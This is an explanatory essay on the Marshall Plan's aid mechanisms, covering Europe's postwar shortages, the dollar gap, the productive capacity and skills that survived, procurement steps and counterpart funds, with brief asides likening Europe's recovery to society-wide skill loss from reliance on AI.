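# The Marshall Plan's technical assistance and productivity missions as outside help for European recovery

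## What was the Marshall Plan, and why did Europe need outside help?

The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, was a programme of American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. It ran from April 1948 until late 1951 or June 1952, depending on the closing date used. According to the 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, a history for members of the US Congress, the United States provided roughly $13.3 billion to sixteen countries, or about $143 billion in 2017 dollars. Most of the money bought food, fuel, raw materials and machinery. A very small part paid for technical assistance, meaning the sharing of knowledge. American experts went to work in Europe, and teams of European managers, technicians and workers visited the United States on productivity missions to study its factories.

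When the Marshall Plan began, the war in Europe had been over for almost three years, and the United States had already sent about $11 billion in aid between July 1945 and December 1947. Why did Western Europe still need more, and why could it not find the means at home?

### Western Europe in 1947

Europe needed outside help partly because of war damage. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The European Recovery Program* (1947), the staffs of the two congressional committees on foreign affairs judged the destruction of mines, factories, machinery and transport to be far greater than in any earlier war. They found in late 1947 that rebuilding had barely begun, although factories in Britain and Scandinavia were producing more than before the war. Coal was the worst bottleneck. France had regained its prewar coal output, but elsewhere mining remained far below its 1938 level. Western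 Europe was on course to import some 40 million tons of American coal in 1947, and by the staffs' account it had never before imported coal from outside Europe.

Damaged transport made that coal expensive. A ton that cost $4 to $6 at a mine in western Pennsylvania cost $16 to $18 by the time it reached Cherbourg or Trieste. Europe had lost much of its merchant fleet, so American ships carried the cargo, and their owners wanted to be paid in dollars.

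The severe winter of 1946–47 froze seed in the ground, and floods in early spring added to the damage, ruining the winter wheat in Britain, France and Germany. A dry June and July did further harm. Several European countries had relied heavily on imported food even before the war, when Britain grew only 32 percent of its own food, and Belgium and Norway 47 percent.

Secretary of State George C. Marshall (1947), in *The Marshall Plan speech*, thought the visible destruction was less serious than the breakdown of trade between town and country. City factories made too little for farmers to buy, so farmers saw no point in selling grain for money they could not use. They fed it to their animals or let fields go to grass. Cities ran short of food, and governments imported it with scarce foreign currency that they needed for reconstruction.

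A panel of business leaders, union officials and academics under the Secretary of Commerce, Averell Harriman, reached much the same diagnosis that November. The President's Committee on Foreign Aid's *European Recovery and American Aid* (1947) traced the circle through the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield. More food for the Ruhr would mean more coal, which would let the nitrate plants make more fertiliser to grow more food. More coal would also mean more steel for mining equipment. A country with ample stocks could have broken the circle at any point by drawing on them, but Europe had run its stocks down. The committee concluded that Europe needed an initial "injection" of food and other goods from outside.

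This was an argument for a particular policy, and it has critics. The Congressional Research Service reports that some believe recovery was already under way, while others believe the real obstacle was bad economic policy, especially price and trade controls. Still, the circular shortages explain how an area with so much industry could get stuck.

### The dollar gap

Western Europe also had to find a way to pay for the injection. Suppose a French mill wants American cotton. The mill has francs, but the American grower wants dollars. France can get dollars by selling something to Americans, by borrowing, or by spending its reserves. If France can do none of these, the mill can't buy the cotton, however many francs it has.

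The European governments' own forecast for 1948, which the President's Committee reprinted, shows the scale of the difficulty. The sixteen countries and western Germany expected to import $5,927 million of goods from the United States and to export $848 million in return. They also expected to pay out, on balance, $558 million for shipping and other services, which economists call invisible items. The sum is short:

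848 − 5,927 − 558 = −5,637 (millions of dollars)

For every $100 of American goods it wanted, Western Europe expected to earn $14 from exports and owe another $9 for services. That left it $95 short, which it had to find elsewhere. This shortage of dollars was called the dollar gap.

The same forecast put the deficit at $1,943 million with the rest of the Americas, but at only $18 million with the rest of the world, on imports of $4.7 billion. Europe could pay for its imports wherever sellers would accept what it had to offer. The committee's members doubted several of the figures because they thought that American suppliers could not deliver all the imports and that the Europeans had overestimated their exports. Their corrections reduced the first-year deficit by between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, but it remained very large.

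Even before the war, Western Europe bought more goods than it sold. It covered the difference with income from foreign investments, shipping, insurance and tourists. Britain had since sold many of its investments to pay for the war, several countries had much smaller merchant fleets, and the tourists had stopped coming. Eastern Europe was also sending less grain than before, and Germany no longer sent its manufactures. Buyers turned to the United States, whose exports to Europe in 1947 were three times the prewar level.

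American officials had watched the gap widen in the spring. The State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records what Will Clayton, a senior official just back from Europe, told colleagues on 28 May 1947. He put the deficit at $5 billion a year, just to maintain a minimum standard of living. This included 30 million tons of coal at $20 a ton and 12 million tons of bread grain at more than $100 a ton. Together they came to over $1.8 billion, more than a third of the deficit, for goods that Europe had once produced itself or bought from its neighbours. The deficit turned out to be larger than he estimated. The Congressional Research Service gives a total gold and dollar deficit of over $8 billion for 1947, falling to $4.5 billion in 1949 and to about half of that in 1952. The account did not roughly balance until the first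 half of 1953.

Earlier American loans had covered the dollar shortage for a time. Congress authorised a loan of $3.75 billion to Britain in July 1946, and by the end of August 1947 the British had drawn all but $400 million of it. The economist Alec Cairncross, in *Marshall Plan*, wrote that by the spring of 1947 many in Washington thought the aid so far had failed to make recovery secure. Without more aid, Europeans would have had to direct their exports towards the dollar countries and buy less from them. According to a note in the 1997 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, this would have meant less imported food and less new equipment, and so slower growth. Cutting imports would have balanced Europe's dollar accounts but made it harder to earn dollars later.

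### From the Harvard speech to military aid

Marshall made his offer in a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. He named no sum and presented no plan. He said that Europe must take the initiative in drawing up a joint programme, and that the United States would help draft it and then support it as far as was practical.

The British and French foreign ministers took up the offer within days and invited the Soviet Union to talks in Paris. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted the Americans to state an amount first and each country to make its own estimates. He regarded a joint survey of resources as meddling in the affairs of independent states. The talks failed. Sixteen governments met in Paris on 12 July, but the countries under Soviet influence stayed away, including Czechoslovakia, which had at first accepted. In September the sixteen presented a four-year programme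 and asked the United States for $19 billion.

That was too slow for the coming winter, so in December Congress approved $522 million of interim aid for France, Italy and Austria. The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* (1948) gave the main programme its legal basis on 3 April 1948. Its stated purpose was to make the participating countries independent of "extraordinary outside economic assistance" by the end of the programme, through higher production, sound currencies and more trade. Congress authorised money for only one year at a time, so its members could reconsider the whole programme annually.

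The American Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA) and the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) ran the programme. Congress made the ECA separate from the State Department, partly for flexibility and partly because many in the Republican majority distrusted a department in Democratic hands. Paul Hoffman, a Republican and the president of the car maker Studebaker, headed the ECA, which kept a regional office of 600 people in Paris and a mission in each country. Each year the OEEC's members submitted their national programmes, argued over how to divide a shrinking sum, and sent the ECA a recommendation. They also used the organisation to press one another to remove limits on imports.

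Most of the money went to the larger economies. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, which took them from the US government's aid agency.

| Recipient | Aid, April 1948 to June 1952 ($ million) | Share of country totals |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,189.8 | 25% |
| France | 2,713.6 | 21% |
| Italy | 1,508.8 | 12% |
| West Germany | 1,390.6 | 11% |
| Netherlands | 1,083.5 | 8% |
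| Eleven other countries | 3,032.5 | 23% |

A further $407 million went to regional schemes, bringing the total to $13,325.8 million. Other estimates range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion because historians disagree about the closing date and which related programmes to count. The sixteen recipients match the sixteen governments that met at the Paris conference, except that they include West Germany instead of Switzerland.

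The Korean War changed the purpose of the aid. In September 1950, three months after the fighting began, the ECA told the Europeans that a growing share would go to rearmament. Aid to Britain stopped that December. The U.S. Senate's *Mutual Security Act of 1951* (1951) completed this change by abolishing the ECA and giving its powers to a new Mutual Security Agency. For Europe in the 1952 fiscal year, the law authorised up to $5,028 million of military aid and $1,022 million of economic aid.

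### Why the United States was willing

The United States could help because the war had left its factories standing and increased their capacity. American officials did not all give the same reason why taxpayers should give the output away.

Clayton's case for aid in May 1947 was partly commercial. He told his colleagues that if Europe collapsed, American exports would drop, surpluses would pile up, and a depression would follow. Six months later the President's Committee on Foreign Aid dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that the country had to give goods away to stay prosperous. Its members saw no spare capacity in the American economy. The immediate danger was inflation, which every shipment of scarce grain or steel made worse. The committee had the stronger argument under the conditions of 1947, because goods were already scarce at home and the United States did not need to subsidize foreign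 demand for them.

The export motive did exist in a weaker form. The same committee accepted that a long decline in Europe would hurt American trade with Europe and with other countries, such as Canada and Australia, that used their earnings from sales to Europe to pay for American goods. Particular industries also secured benefits for themselves when Congress wrote the law. It required at least half of the tonnage bought in the United States to travel in American ships where these were available at market rates, at least a quarter of the donated wheat to go through American flour mills, and surplus farm products to come, with few exceptions, from American farms.

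Fear of communism mattered more. Communist parties were large in France and Italy, and Britain had announced early in 1947 that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. Marshall told his Harvard audience that American policy was not directed against any country or doctrine, but the committee put it more bluntly. It said that the political interest in European recovery overshadowed the humanitarian and economic ones, because Communists would win "by default" wherever misery lasted long enough.

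The administration had set up the committee partly to win over a sceptical Congress, and its officials found that warning of the communist threat persuaded people better than anything else they tried. A Communist coup in Czechoslovakia shortly before the debate helped them further. Documents written to sell a policy are weak evidence of why officials wanted it. Better evidence comes from after 1950, when recovery and defence competed for funds and Congress gave far more to defence. This suggests that security had mattered a great deal from the start.

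### The outside reservoir

Western Europe's economy was damaged in 1947, but the United States had a working one that could supply goods, credit and people who knew how to do the work. The 1948 Act allowed the head of the ECA to procure any commodity that recovery required, to supply it as a grant or on credit, and to provide "technical information and assistance".

The three stocks do different jobs. Goods break the circle of shortages, as food for the Ruhr would. Credit, which here includes outright grants, bridges the dollar gap by letting people use goods before they can pay for them. Know-how changes what people can do with the goods, and the productivity missions were one way to transfer it. Supplying goods or credit leaves the giver with less, but sharing know-how does not. An American engineer who explained a production line to French visitors still knew how to run it afterwards.

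The Marshall Plan is a useful case for people who study dependence on AI because Europe could get help from the United States, where workers had never stopped doing the work. If people in every sector and country handed their tasks and decisions to AI systems and lost their skills through disuse, there might be no country left that could help.

Even in 1947, outside supplies were limited. The Paris conference put Europe's need for imported grain at about 30 million tons and conceded that the outside world could supply 25 million at most, with about 9 million of that from the United States. American farmers wanted more farm machinery than American manufacturers could make, and heavy electrical equipment was scarcer still. The President's Committee did not think shipments alone could restore Europe, however large they were. Even in its depressed state, the region produced far more than the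 United States could send. The committee compared the aid to a spark for an engine, which assumes that Europe's economy was still capable of running.

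## What productive capacity and skill had survived in Europe?

Most of the productive capacity that American aid was meant to revive had survived the war. Even in West Germany, after years of heavy bombing, industry had more plant and machinery in 1948 than before the war. It lacked coal deliveries to its factories, food for its workers and housing near their workplaces.

### Factories and machines

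The first accounts in postwar West Germany put the industrial capital stock (factory buildings, plant and machinery) at less than two-thirds of its level in 1936 or 1939. The economic historian Tamás Vonyó explains in *The Audit of Defeat* (2018) that these accounts exaggerated the damage and overlooked how much Germany had built just before and during the war.

Annual investment in West German industry doubled between 1936 and 1939, then rose another 20 percent by 1942. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which sent over a thousand staff to collect German records, estimated that Germany's stock of machine tools grew from about 1.3 million in 1938 to 2.1 million in 1943. Most German metalworking plants ran a single shift, while American and British factories ran such machines around the clock. Germany therefore ended the war with surplus machines, many of them new.

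Bombing and ground fighting destroyed about 17 percent of West German industrial capital and seriously damaged only 6.5 percent of machinery and equipment. Factories were numerous, scattered and hard to identify from the air, so Allied bombers did more harm by hitting transport and housing. Between August 1944 and February 1945, the Ruhr's monthly coal output fell by more than half, yet its stocks of coal and coke grew fivefold because trains and barges could not take them away.

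The Allies then planned to dismantle about 1,800 West German plants as reparations, but they cut the list to about 1,000 in 1947 and never finished dismantling those. West German industry lost roughly 4 percent of its capital to removals and almost another 3 percent because owners who expected to lose their plants stopped repairing them.

Estimates of the net result differ. Vonyó's *The Audit of Defeat* cites a 1958 calculation that industrial capital grew by 75 percent between 1936 and 1943, but his VoxEU column puts the growth from 1936 to 1945 at only 20 percent for Germany and 30 percent for Italy. Bombing can't account for the difference, since a 17 percent loss would still leave capital at about 145, taking 1936 as 100. The higher figure probably counts new plant without subtracting old plant that wore out in the same years. The lower figure is safer, and after dismantling and neglect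 it would leave capital at about 112 in 1948.

Some industries did much worse than average. Bombers wrecked much of the synthetic fuel industry, and the Allies dismantled nearly all of the aircraft industry's machinery. In the Soviet zone, industrial capital had grown by more than 40 percent between 1936 and 1944, but by 1948 it had fallen to barely four-fifths of the prewar level.

Italy's industry survived the war well because most of it stood in the north, away from the main fighting. Raftopoulos (2009), in *Italian Economic Reconstruction and the Marshall Plan*, reports that engineering and electrical firms could restart with about 30 percent more capacity than before the war, and that textile mills were almost undamaged. Steelworks had suffered more. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, wrote in its annual report (BIS, 1948) that Britain, France, Belgium,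 the Netherlands, Italy and Austria had practically finished repairing the war damage to their industrial capacity. Europe also generated 30 percent more electricity in 1947 than in 1938.

### Output before the Marshall Plan

Capacity is useful only if people can run it. The table below shows industrial output as a percentage of its prewar level.

| Country | At the end of the fighting | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 |
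|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | – | 135 | 140 | 150 |
| Norway | – | 100 | 115 | 124 |
| Belgium | 30–40 | 85–95 (year end) | – | 121 |
| United Kingdom | – | 92 | 100 | 117 |
| Netherlands | 30–40 | 74 | 94 | 113 |
| France | 30–40 | 85–95 (year end) | – | 111 |
| Italy | 20 | 60 (year end) | – | 99 |
| Austria | – | – | – | 91 |
| Greece | – | 54 | 67 | 73 |
| West Germany | about 20 (early 1946) | nearly 40 (year end) | – | 52 |

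The figures for the end of the fighting and for the end of 1946 come mostly from the Committee of European Economic Co-operation's *General Report* (1947), the programme that the sixteen governments drew up in Paris. The British and Greek figures for 1946 and 1947 come from the BIS, and the German figures for 1946 come from Vonyó. The rest come from two tables in West Germany's official yearbook, *Index der industriellen Produktion* and *Index der industriellen Produktion 1938 und 1946 bis 1952 nach Indexgruppen*, converted here to a prewar base. The base year is 1938 for most countries, but 1937 for Austria, 1939 for Greece and 1936 for the German figures before 1948. National statisticians also used different methods, so small differences between countries mean little.

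By 1947, the last year before Marshall goods began to arrive in the spring of 1948, British industry was back at its prewar level, Norway and Sweden were above theirs, and the Netherlands was close. However, the BIS credits part of the rapid growth of 1946 to raw materials that came through earlier foreign aid, including aid from the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA).

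Using 1938 as the prewar base also makes some countries' recovery look stronger than it was, because 1938 was a slack year. French steelworks made 6.2 million tons that year but had made 9.7 million in their best year before the war, so matching 1938 output did not mean reaching full capacity.

Germany was the main exception, and it held the others back. The sixteen countries made 26.7 million tons of steel in 1947, slightly more than in 1938, while western Germany made 3.6 million tons, down from 20.8 million. Western Germany also accounted for about two-thirds of the region's coal shortfall. Historians have disputed how far to trust the official German output figures for 1948 and 1949 (Ritschl 1985), but the gap between Germany and the other countries is too wide to be explained by errors in an index.

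In the winter of 1946–47, German industry had plenty of machinery but produced little, mainly because of poor transport. Frost closed the waterways, and the railways had lost nearly two-fifths of their locomotives to damage and neglect. Ruhr miners raised their daily output by 24 percent between October and March, but coal stocks at the mines almost quadrupled while factories elsewhere shut for lack of fuel. The occupation authorities then gave railway equipment priority across the industries that made it, using plans from the German wartime armaments ministry. By November 1947, before the Marshall Plan existed, German workshops had cleared the bottleneck, and the number of working locomotives was back to its prewar level.

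### Jánossy's reconstruction thesis

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy explained the speed of postwar recoveries by arguing that all economic miracles are reconstruction periods. He published this argument in Hungarian, then in German in 1969, and in English as *The end of the economic miracle*.

Jánossy argued that what an economy can produce in the long run depends on its people's skills. Fitters, chemists, draughtsmen and managers need schooling and years of practice, so a country's potential output follows a fairly steady trend. War can push actual output far below that trend by wrecking plant, cutting off supplies and scattering workers, but most of the skills survive. When a factory gets a new lathe or a delivery of coal, output jumps because someone there already knows how to use it. Growth slows once output catches up with the trend, because further growth requires people to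 learn new skills.

This means that reconstruction continues until output reaches its potential, even after it has regained its prewar level. Suppose that a country's output was 100 in 1938 and that its potential grows by 2 percent a year. By 1948 its potential is 122, but its output is only 60. If output then grows by 8 percent a year, it passes 100 in less than seven years but takes more than twelve to catch up with potential, which keeps rising in the meantime. For the last five or six of those years, the country's growth can seem miraculous, although it is still recovering.

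Tarján (2002), in *Jánossy's Trendline Theory in the Light of the New Growth Theory*, credits Jánossy with using these trendlines to forecast the 1970s recession a decade in advance. That is impressive, but it is one forecast, and the 1970s also brought an oil shock that no trendline could have predicted. A deeper difficulty is that economists cannot observe the trend directly. They have to project it from past output, and a steeper line makes the gap look larger and the reconstruction longer.

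Many economists have instead attributed Europe's fast growth to structural modernisation, above all the movement of workers from farms into more productive industrial jobs. Kelly (2025), in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age*, describes how the reconstruction thesis has cast doubt on this older view. Both explanations can be true, and the disagreement is over how much each contributed and for how long. In the VoxEU column, Vonyó reports that statistical studies confirm a reconstruction effect in the early postwar years, and that his own work finds it lasting until the end of the boom. Jánossy's explanation seems hard to avoid for the late 1940s, when output was plainly below what people had recently shown they could produce.

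Jánossy's thesis also explains why some places recovered badly. The expulsion of ethnic Germans left industrial districts in Czechoslovakia's Sudetenland and in the former eastern provinces of Prussia without most of their prewar workers. Many enterprises there had no one with the skills to run them. The thesis implies that a quick rebound is unlikely in such a place, or in an economy whose people have lost their skills by leaving the work to AI.

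### Refugees and trained workers

West Germany's population, by contrast, grew from fewer than 40 million in 1939 to almost 48 million in 1950, despite some 4 million war deaths, and its labour force grew by more than 12 percent. The population would have shrunk without the arrival by 1950 of nearly 7.9 million expellees (ethnic Germans who had lived in eastern Europe or Germany's lost provinces) and about 1.6 million refugees from what became East Germany.

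The newcomers were more often of working age than the existing population, and more willing to change jobs. Between 1939 and 1950, 48 percent of them changed occupations or changed jobs within the same occupation, compared with 34 percent of other West Germans. Vonyó treats this mobility as an economic advantage, but it was also a sign of wasted skills, since a toolmaker who became a farmhand would count as having changed occupations.

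Many established workers had kept using their skills. Industrial firms had made such large profits during the war that they could afford to keep their skilled staff when output collapsed. The armaments boom had also drawn more people into making machinery, vehicles and other capital goods. *Zur Einwirkung des Zweiten Weltkriegs*, a study of the German machine-tool industry, reports that the share of West German industrial workers in these trades rose from 24 percent in 1936 to 39 percent in 1944, and was still 30 percent in 1950.

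Workers and machines were in different places. Bombing had destroyed city housing, and millions of evacuees and expellees were stuck in villages with little work. Expellees made up a third of the population of rural Schleswig-Holstein but only 7 percent of Hamburg's. *The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó 2012) shows statistically that a labour shortage held back urban industry and left capacity idle until the cities rebuilt their housing. In an earlier working paper, Vonyó found that capital per worker had risen between 1939 and 1950, most of all in heavy industry.

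These findings change Jánossy's account in one important respect. In West Germany's large firms, workers were scarcer than machines. Output was still well below its potential, so the thesis holds, but new housing would have done more to close the gap than new machine tools.

Hiring more miners did not make up for a lack of trained ones either. The Ruhr mines employed 38 percent more miners in 1947 than in 1936, but output per miner fell from 1.6 tons per shift before the war to little more than half of that in 1946. Many of the recruits were unskilled men from the countryside. Hunger, worn-out machinery and the removal of managers for political reasons also lowered output, so the lack of training explains only part of the fall.

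Food was so scarce that an industrial worker typically spent four or five days of a six-day week in the factory and the rest looking for food.

### Machinery from European makers

Damaged countries could get some of their machinery from within Europe instead of from the United States. The Committee of European Economic Co-operation expected the sixteen countries and western Germany to need $3.7 billion of mining equipment and $5.3 billion of generating plant over four years, and to make about 90 percent of each themselves. Britain's share of the mining programme was more than $1 billion, and British factories were to supply virtually all of it. Equipment made up only about $4.5 billion of the $35.2 billion of goods the region planned to import from the Americas.

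The capacity behind these forecasts was real, although they were part of what amounted to an application for aid and the governments had good reason to stress self-help. British yards launched more than half of the world's new merchant shipping in 1947, and British exports were 8 percent above their 1938 volume. Sweden and Switzerland had stayed out of the war with their factories intact, and firms such as Sweden's ASEA and Switzerland's Brown Boveri had long exported generators and electric locomotives. Neighbouring countries could often pay for such goods with their own exports under bilateral trade agreements, which saved dollars.

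West Germany was the continent's leading exporter of capital goods but the supplier least able to deliver them. The Allied plan of 1946 limited its engineering output and banned some products, including ball bearings and heavy tractors. Shortages of coal and steel held its machine makers back further. Their old customers had to wait, go without, or find dollars to buy American machines.

### Inputs that Europe could not replace quickly

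Food was the hardest to replace. The region's bread grain harvest fell from 34 million tons before the war to 21.4 million in 1947–48, and France's fell by more than half. A good season could restore much of the grain harvest, but livestock would take longer because farmers needed imported feed to rebuild their herds. Even if everything went well, the committee expected meat production in 1950–51 to be 10 percent below its prewar level.

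Western Europe had to import several raw materials. It had almost no oil of its own, and it bought its cotton and much of its copper and other non-ferrous metals abroad. Before the war the Soviet Union and the Baltic states had supplied a quarter of its sawn softwood and 30 percent of its pitprops, the timbers that hold up mine roofs, but they now needed their timber at home. Sweden could send more pitprops if it had the coal to produce them, but a shortage of pitprops was limiting coal production elsewhere.

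Europe also could not supply all the equipment it needed. American firms specialised in heavy tractors, certain oil-refining equipment and continuous wide strip mills, which roll steel into the long sheets used for car bodies and cans. Europe could build freight cars, but the war had destroyed 300,000 out of 2 million and damaged another 800,000. The committee did not expect European works to make up the loss by 1951.

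Trained labour was short almost everywhere except Italy. The committee thought Italy's 2 million surplus workers could fill every vacancy in the other countries "if suitably trained", but they would need food and housing when they arrived.

The committee thought most of the imports were for the "day-to-day running" of the economy, with relatively little for major capital projects. Some shortages, though, resulted from policy. Before the war, German steelmakers had bought two-thirds of their iron ore abroad, mainly from Sweden. Sweden still had the ore, but the occupation authorities, short of foreign currency, banned all ore imports until 1948. German steelworks had to use poorer domestic ore, which took more coal to smelt.

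## How did American goods and credit reach European firms?

American aid reached European firms mostly through ordinary trade, by letting them buy American goods with their own currencies. A French factory that wanted an American machine ordered it from the maker and paid for it in francs. The United States paid the maker in dollars, and the French government put a matching sum of francs into an account that it could draw on only with American consent.

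### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a French engineering firm wants an American machine tool for delivery in spring 1950. The machine costs $10,000, including freight. France has few dollars to spare, so the firm asks its government for a share of the country's aid. Sliger (1950), in *The Role and Effect of the Economic Cooperation Administration Counterpart Funds*, described what happened after such a request, drawing largely on the ECA's own reports.

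The ECA planned its aid by the quarter. At the start of December 1949, about four months before the quarter began, it set a dollar allotment for France, an instalment of the annual sum the OEEC had recommended. The French government then had a month to apply to spend the allotment on particular goods. The ECA judged these requests against a set scheme of priorities, according to *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*. At the end of January, sixty days before the quarter began, its commodity branches in Washington issued procurement authorisations. Each gave a dollar amount, a type of goods, a quarter and the area where the buyer had to find the goods. The French government divided its authorisation for machinery among importers, and the firm got $10,000 of it.

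The firm could now place its order. Congress had told the ECA to use private trade as much as possible, so the agency financed purchases but did not make them, though a government office sometimes bought on behalf of importers. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Marshall Plan and How It Works* (2014) explains that the ECA could issue a letter of commitment, which bound the United States to pay. The importer paid the American supplier with a cheque drawn on an American bank, and the ECA covered the cheque in dollars.

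The firm still owed its own government francs. After the devaluation of September 1949, a dollar cost 350 francs:

10,000 × 350 = 3,500,000 francs

A year earlier, the ECA had valued francs at 300 to the dollar when it released some of France's money. At that rate, a $10,000 machine would have cost 3 million francs. A weaker franc made American goods more expensive for French firms even when the United States was paying for them.

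The United Nations Treaty Series' *Economic Cooperation Agreement* (1948) gives the terms that France accepted. Whenever the ECA notified the French government of a grant's dollar cost, the government had to deposit the equivalent in francs in a special account at the Bank of France. Five percent of each deposit, or 175,000 francs for this machine, was for American use. The other 3,325,000 francs belonged to France, but the two governments had to agree on how to spend them.

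Governments often deposited the money late because they waited until the ECA had spent its dollars. They had to deposit the full amount, whatever the goods had sold for at home. A government that sold imported wheat cheaply to hold down the price of bread had to make up the difference from its own budget.

### What the dollars bought

At first the ECA paid mainly for basic supplies such as food and fuel. The Congressional Research Service estimates that food, feed, fertiliser and fuel made up roughly half of the aid in early 1948, and raw materials and machinery only 20 percent. By 1949 the first group's share had fallen to 27 percent and the second's had risen to roughly half. The rest presumably included freight, which the grants also covered. Italy changed more slowly. Raftopoulos reports that food was still its main import under the programme in 1948–49, and that equipment and raw materials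 overtook food only in 1950.

Individual purchases varied widely. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Examples of Marshall Plan Aid* includes $50 million of tuberculosis medicine, a wharf in North Borneo for exporting rubber, and machine tools for Ford's British company to make cars, trucks and tractors.

These categories do not reliably show what the aid changed, because a country that would have bought wheat anyway could let the Americans pay for it and spend its own dollars on copper. Italy came close to doing this with the interim aid of late 1947. Its foreign minister warned Washington that food shortages might lead to a communist revolt, but more than 60 percent of what Italy asked for, some $115 million, was industrial raw materials. With the aid, the government did not have to choose between cutting food imports and slowing the factories.

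Machinery was a small part of the total. By June 1951 the ECA had approved 139 projects that combined imported equipment with local money, including at least 27 for electric power and 32 for iron and steel. They cost $2.25 billion altogether, and Marshall dollars paid for $565 million of that, or about 4 percent of all spending under the programme. (This leaves out machines that firms bought through general procurement, like the one in the example.)

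Even so little equipment could make a large difference if it removed a bottleneck. A factory might have the workers, presses and paint shop to make 100 trucks a day, but a worn-out boring machine that can finish only 60 engine blocks. A new boring machine would raise output by two-thirds by putting the idle capacity to use, although it might account for less than one percent of the plant's value.

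This works only if the factory has enough steel and coal for the other 40 trucks. Otherwise the new machine will stand idle too. The factory must also be unable to get the machine elsewhere. If a Swedish firm could deliver an equally good one next month in exchange for French exports, the American machine has saved France some money but isn't responsible for the extra 40 trucks a day. Most mining and generating equipment had a European alternative, but continuous wide strip mills and heavy tractors mostly did not. A steelmaker without a strip mill could have plenty of steel and still be unable to roll enough wide sheet for car bodies. The dispute over how much the aid added to growth is partly about how many European factories were in this position.

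### Grants and loans

More than 90 percent of the aid came as grants. The Congressional Research Service estimates grants at $11.7 billion and loans at $1.14 billion. The loans carried a low interest rate of 2.5 percent, starting in 1952. Borrowers had to begin repaying principal by 1956 and had up to 35 years to finish.

Most of the lending came early, because Congress had set aside $1 billion of the first year's money for loans and guarantees. By the end of June 1949 the ECA had lent $972 million and granted $4,948 million, so loans made up 16 percent of the aid. For the following year it expected to lend only $150 million, or 4 percent of that year's aid. Paul Hoffman, who ran the ECA, thought further loans would be self-defeating, because repaying them would widen the dollar gap.

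Britain had already run into the problem with dollar loans. It had to repay its 1946 loan in dollars, and a year later it was short of dollars again and owed more.

Marshall's test for choosing between loans and grants, which Sliger quotes, was whether the United States could reasonably expect repayment. Where it could not, he thought grants should pay for food, fuel, fertiliser, essential raw materials, and equipment that a country needed immediately for repairs. The ECA had to consult a council of American financial officials on each case but could overrule them. The Export-Import Bank, a US government bank, then ran the loans. A country that borrowed did not have to make a counterpart deposit, since it would eventually pay for the goods in dollars.

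The United States made some dollar grants on the condition that the receiving country let its neighbours buy an equal value of its exports without paying for them in the usual way. The neighbours then made the counterpart deposit. Each dollar of this conditional aid bought American goods for one country and released European goods to another.

### Relief before 1948

UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency founded in 1943, sent food, clothing, fuel, medicine and farm supplies to liberated countries that could not pay for them. In 1946 it offered Italy about $450 million of goods, equal to 45 percent of the country's estimated imports that year and 4.2 percent of its national product. The Italian government sold the goods and put the proceeds into a "lira fund" for reconstruction. UNRRA's mostly American staff wanted to use the fund to raise investment and consumption. The treasury minister,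 Epicarmo Corbino, opposed more public spending and often fought them over it.

The occupied zones of Germany had a separate American programme, Government and Relief in Occupied Areas, which provided about $1.6 billion between July 1946 and March 1950. About two-thirds of that was spent on food, fertiliser, seed and motor fuel. France got help through agreements with the United States in May 1946, in which it settled its wartime lend-lease account and agreed to take over surplus American military property (United Nations Treaty Series, 1951).

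Counterpart funds grew out of earlier aid programmes. American officials had suggested local deposits as early as 1940, during the first discussions of lend-lease, but dropped the idea because nobody could separate military supplies from civilian ones. UNRRA's planners revived it, hoping that selling relief goods would take money out of circulation and so hold down prices, but governments spent the proceeds at once. Congress tried again in May 1947 with $350 million of relief, but American officials found it almost impossible to learn how much of the food governments had sold rather than given away, so they could not tell how large the deposits should be. From December 1947 Congress tied the deposit to the dollar cost of the aid.

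### How four countries used their counterpart funds

By the end of 1951, counterpart funds worth $8.6 billion had become available. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who steered the 1948 Act through the Senate, had promised that the grants would do "double duty", once as goods and again as local money. They did so only in a limited sense. A dam needs cement, steel and labourers, and francs in a bank account do not add to a country's supply of any of them. The American machine was help from outside, but the 3.3 million francs were a claim on things that France already had, so adding the two together counts the aid twice.

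Counterpart did affect inflation, though, depending on what a government did with it. When the engineering firm paid for its machine, 3.5 million francs left circulation and stayed out as long as they sat in the account. If the government used them to repay the central bank, they were out of circulation permanently. If it repaid private bondholders, the money went to people who might spend it. If it built a dam, the money returned to circulation as wages and orders, but the government did not have to create new money to pay for it.

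A government had to persuade the ECA's mission in its capital, then the regional office in Paris, then Washington before it could spend any of the money. Sliger's figures show how differently three governments had used the money by April 1950.

| Country | Counterpart released | Repaying government debt | Investment in production | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £200.6 million | 99% | less than 1% | less than 1% |
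| France | 443 billion francs | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| West Germany | 1,405 million marks | none | 62% | 38% |

Britain had full employment and was exporting so much of its output that people had more money than there were goods to buy. The British government and the ECA agreed that investing the pounds would push up prices, so they used them to cancel short-term debt to the Bank of England. In October 1949 the ECA stopped releasing pounds for this purpose while it studied the effects. Sliger thought that Britain should now spend the money on coal mines, housing and better marketing. He was right that Britain needed higher productivity, but with nearly everyone at work, the builders and engineers would have had to leave other jobs.

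France made the opposite choice and spent the money on the Monnet Plan, which was named after the official Jean Monnet and dated from January 1947, five months before Marshall's speech. The plan set four-year production targets for coal, electricity, steel, cement, farm machinery and transport, and called for large imports of machinery and raw materials. Electricity and gas received about 160 billion francs of counterpart, and coal mining 80 billion. French mining machinery was 27 years old on average, although the recommended limit was 15 years. According to the ECA, counterpart supplied four-fifths of the money for electric power facilities, three-quarters for improving the coal mines and one-third for rebuilding the railways.

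The Congressional Research Service notes that some credit American aid with the Monnet Plan's success. The shares above are limited evidence for this, because France could in principle have raised the same francs through taxes or loans, although that would have been very hard in 1948, with prices rising fast and a series of weak governments. The dollars are stronger evidence, since no French tax could have produced them.

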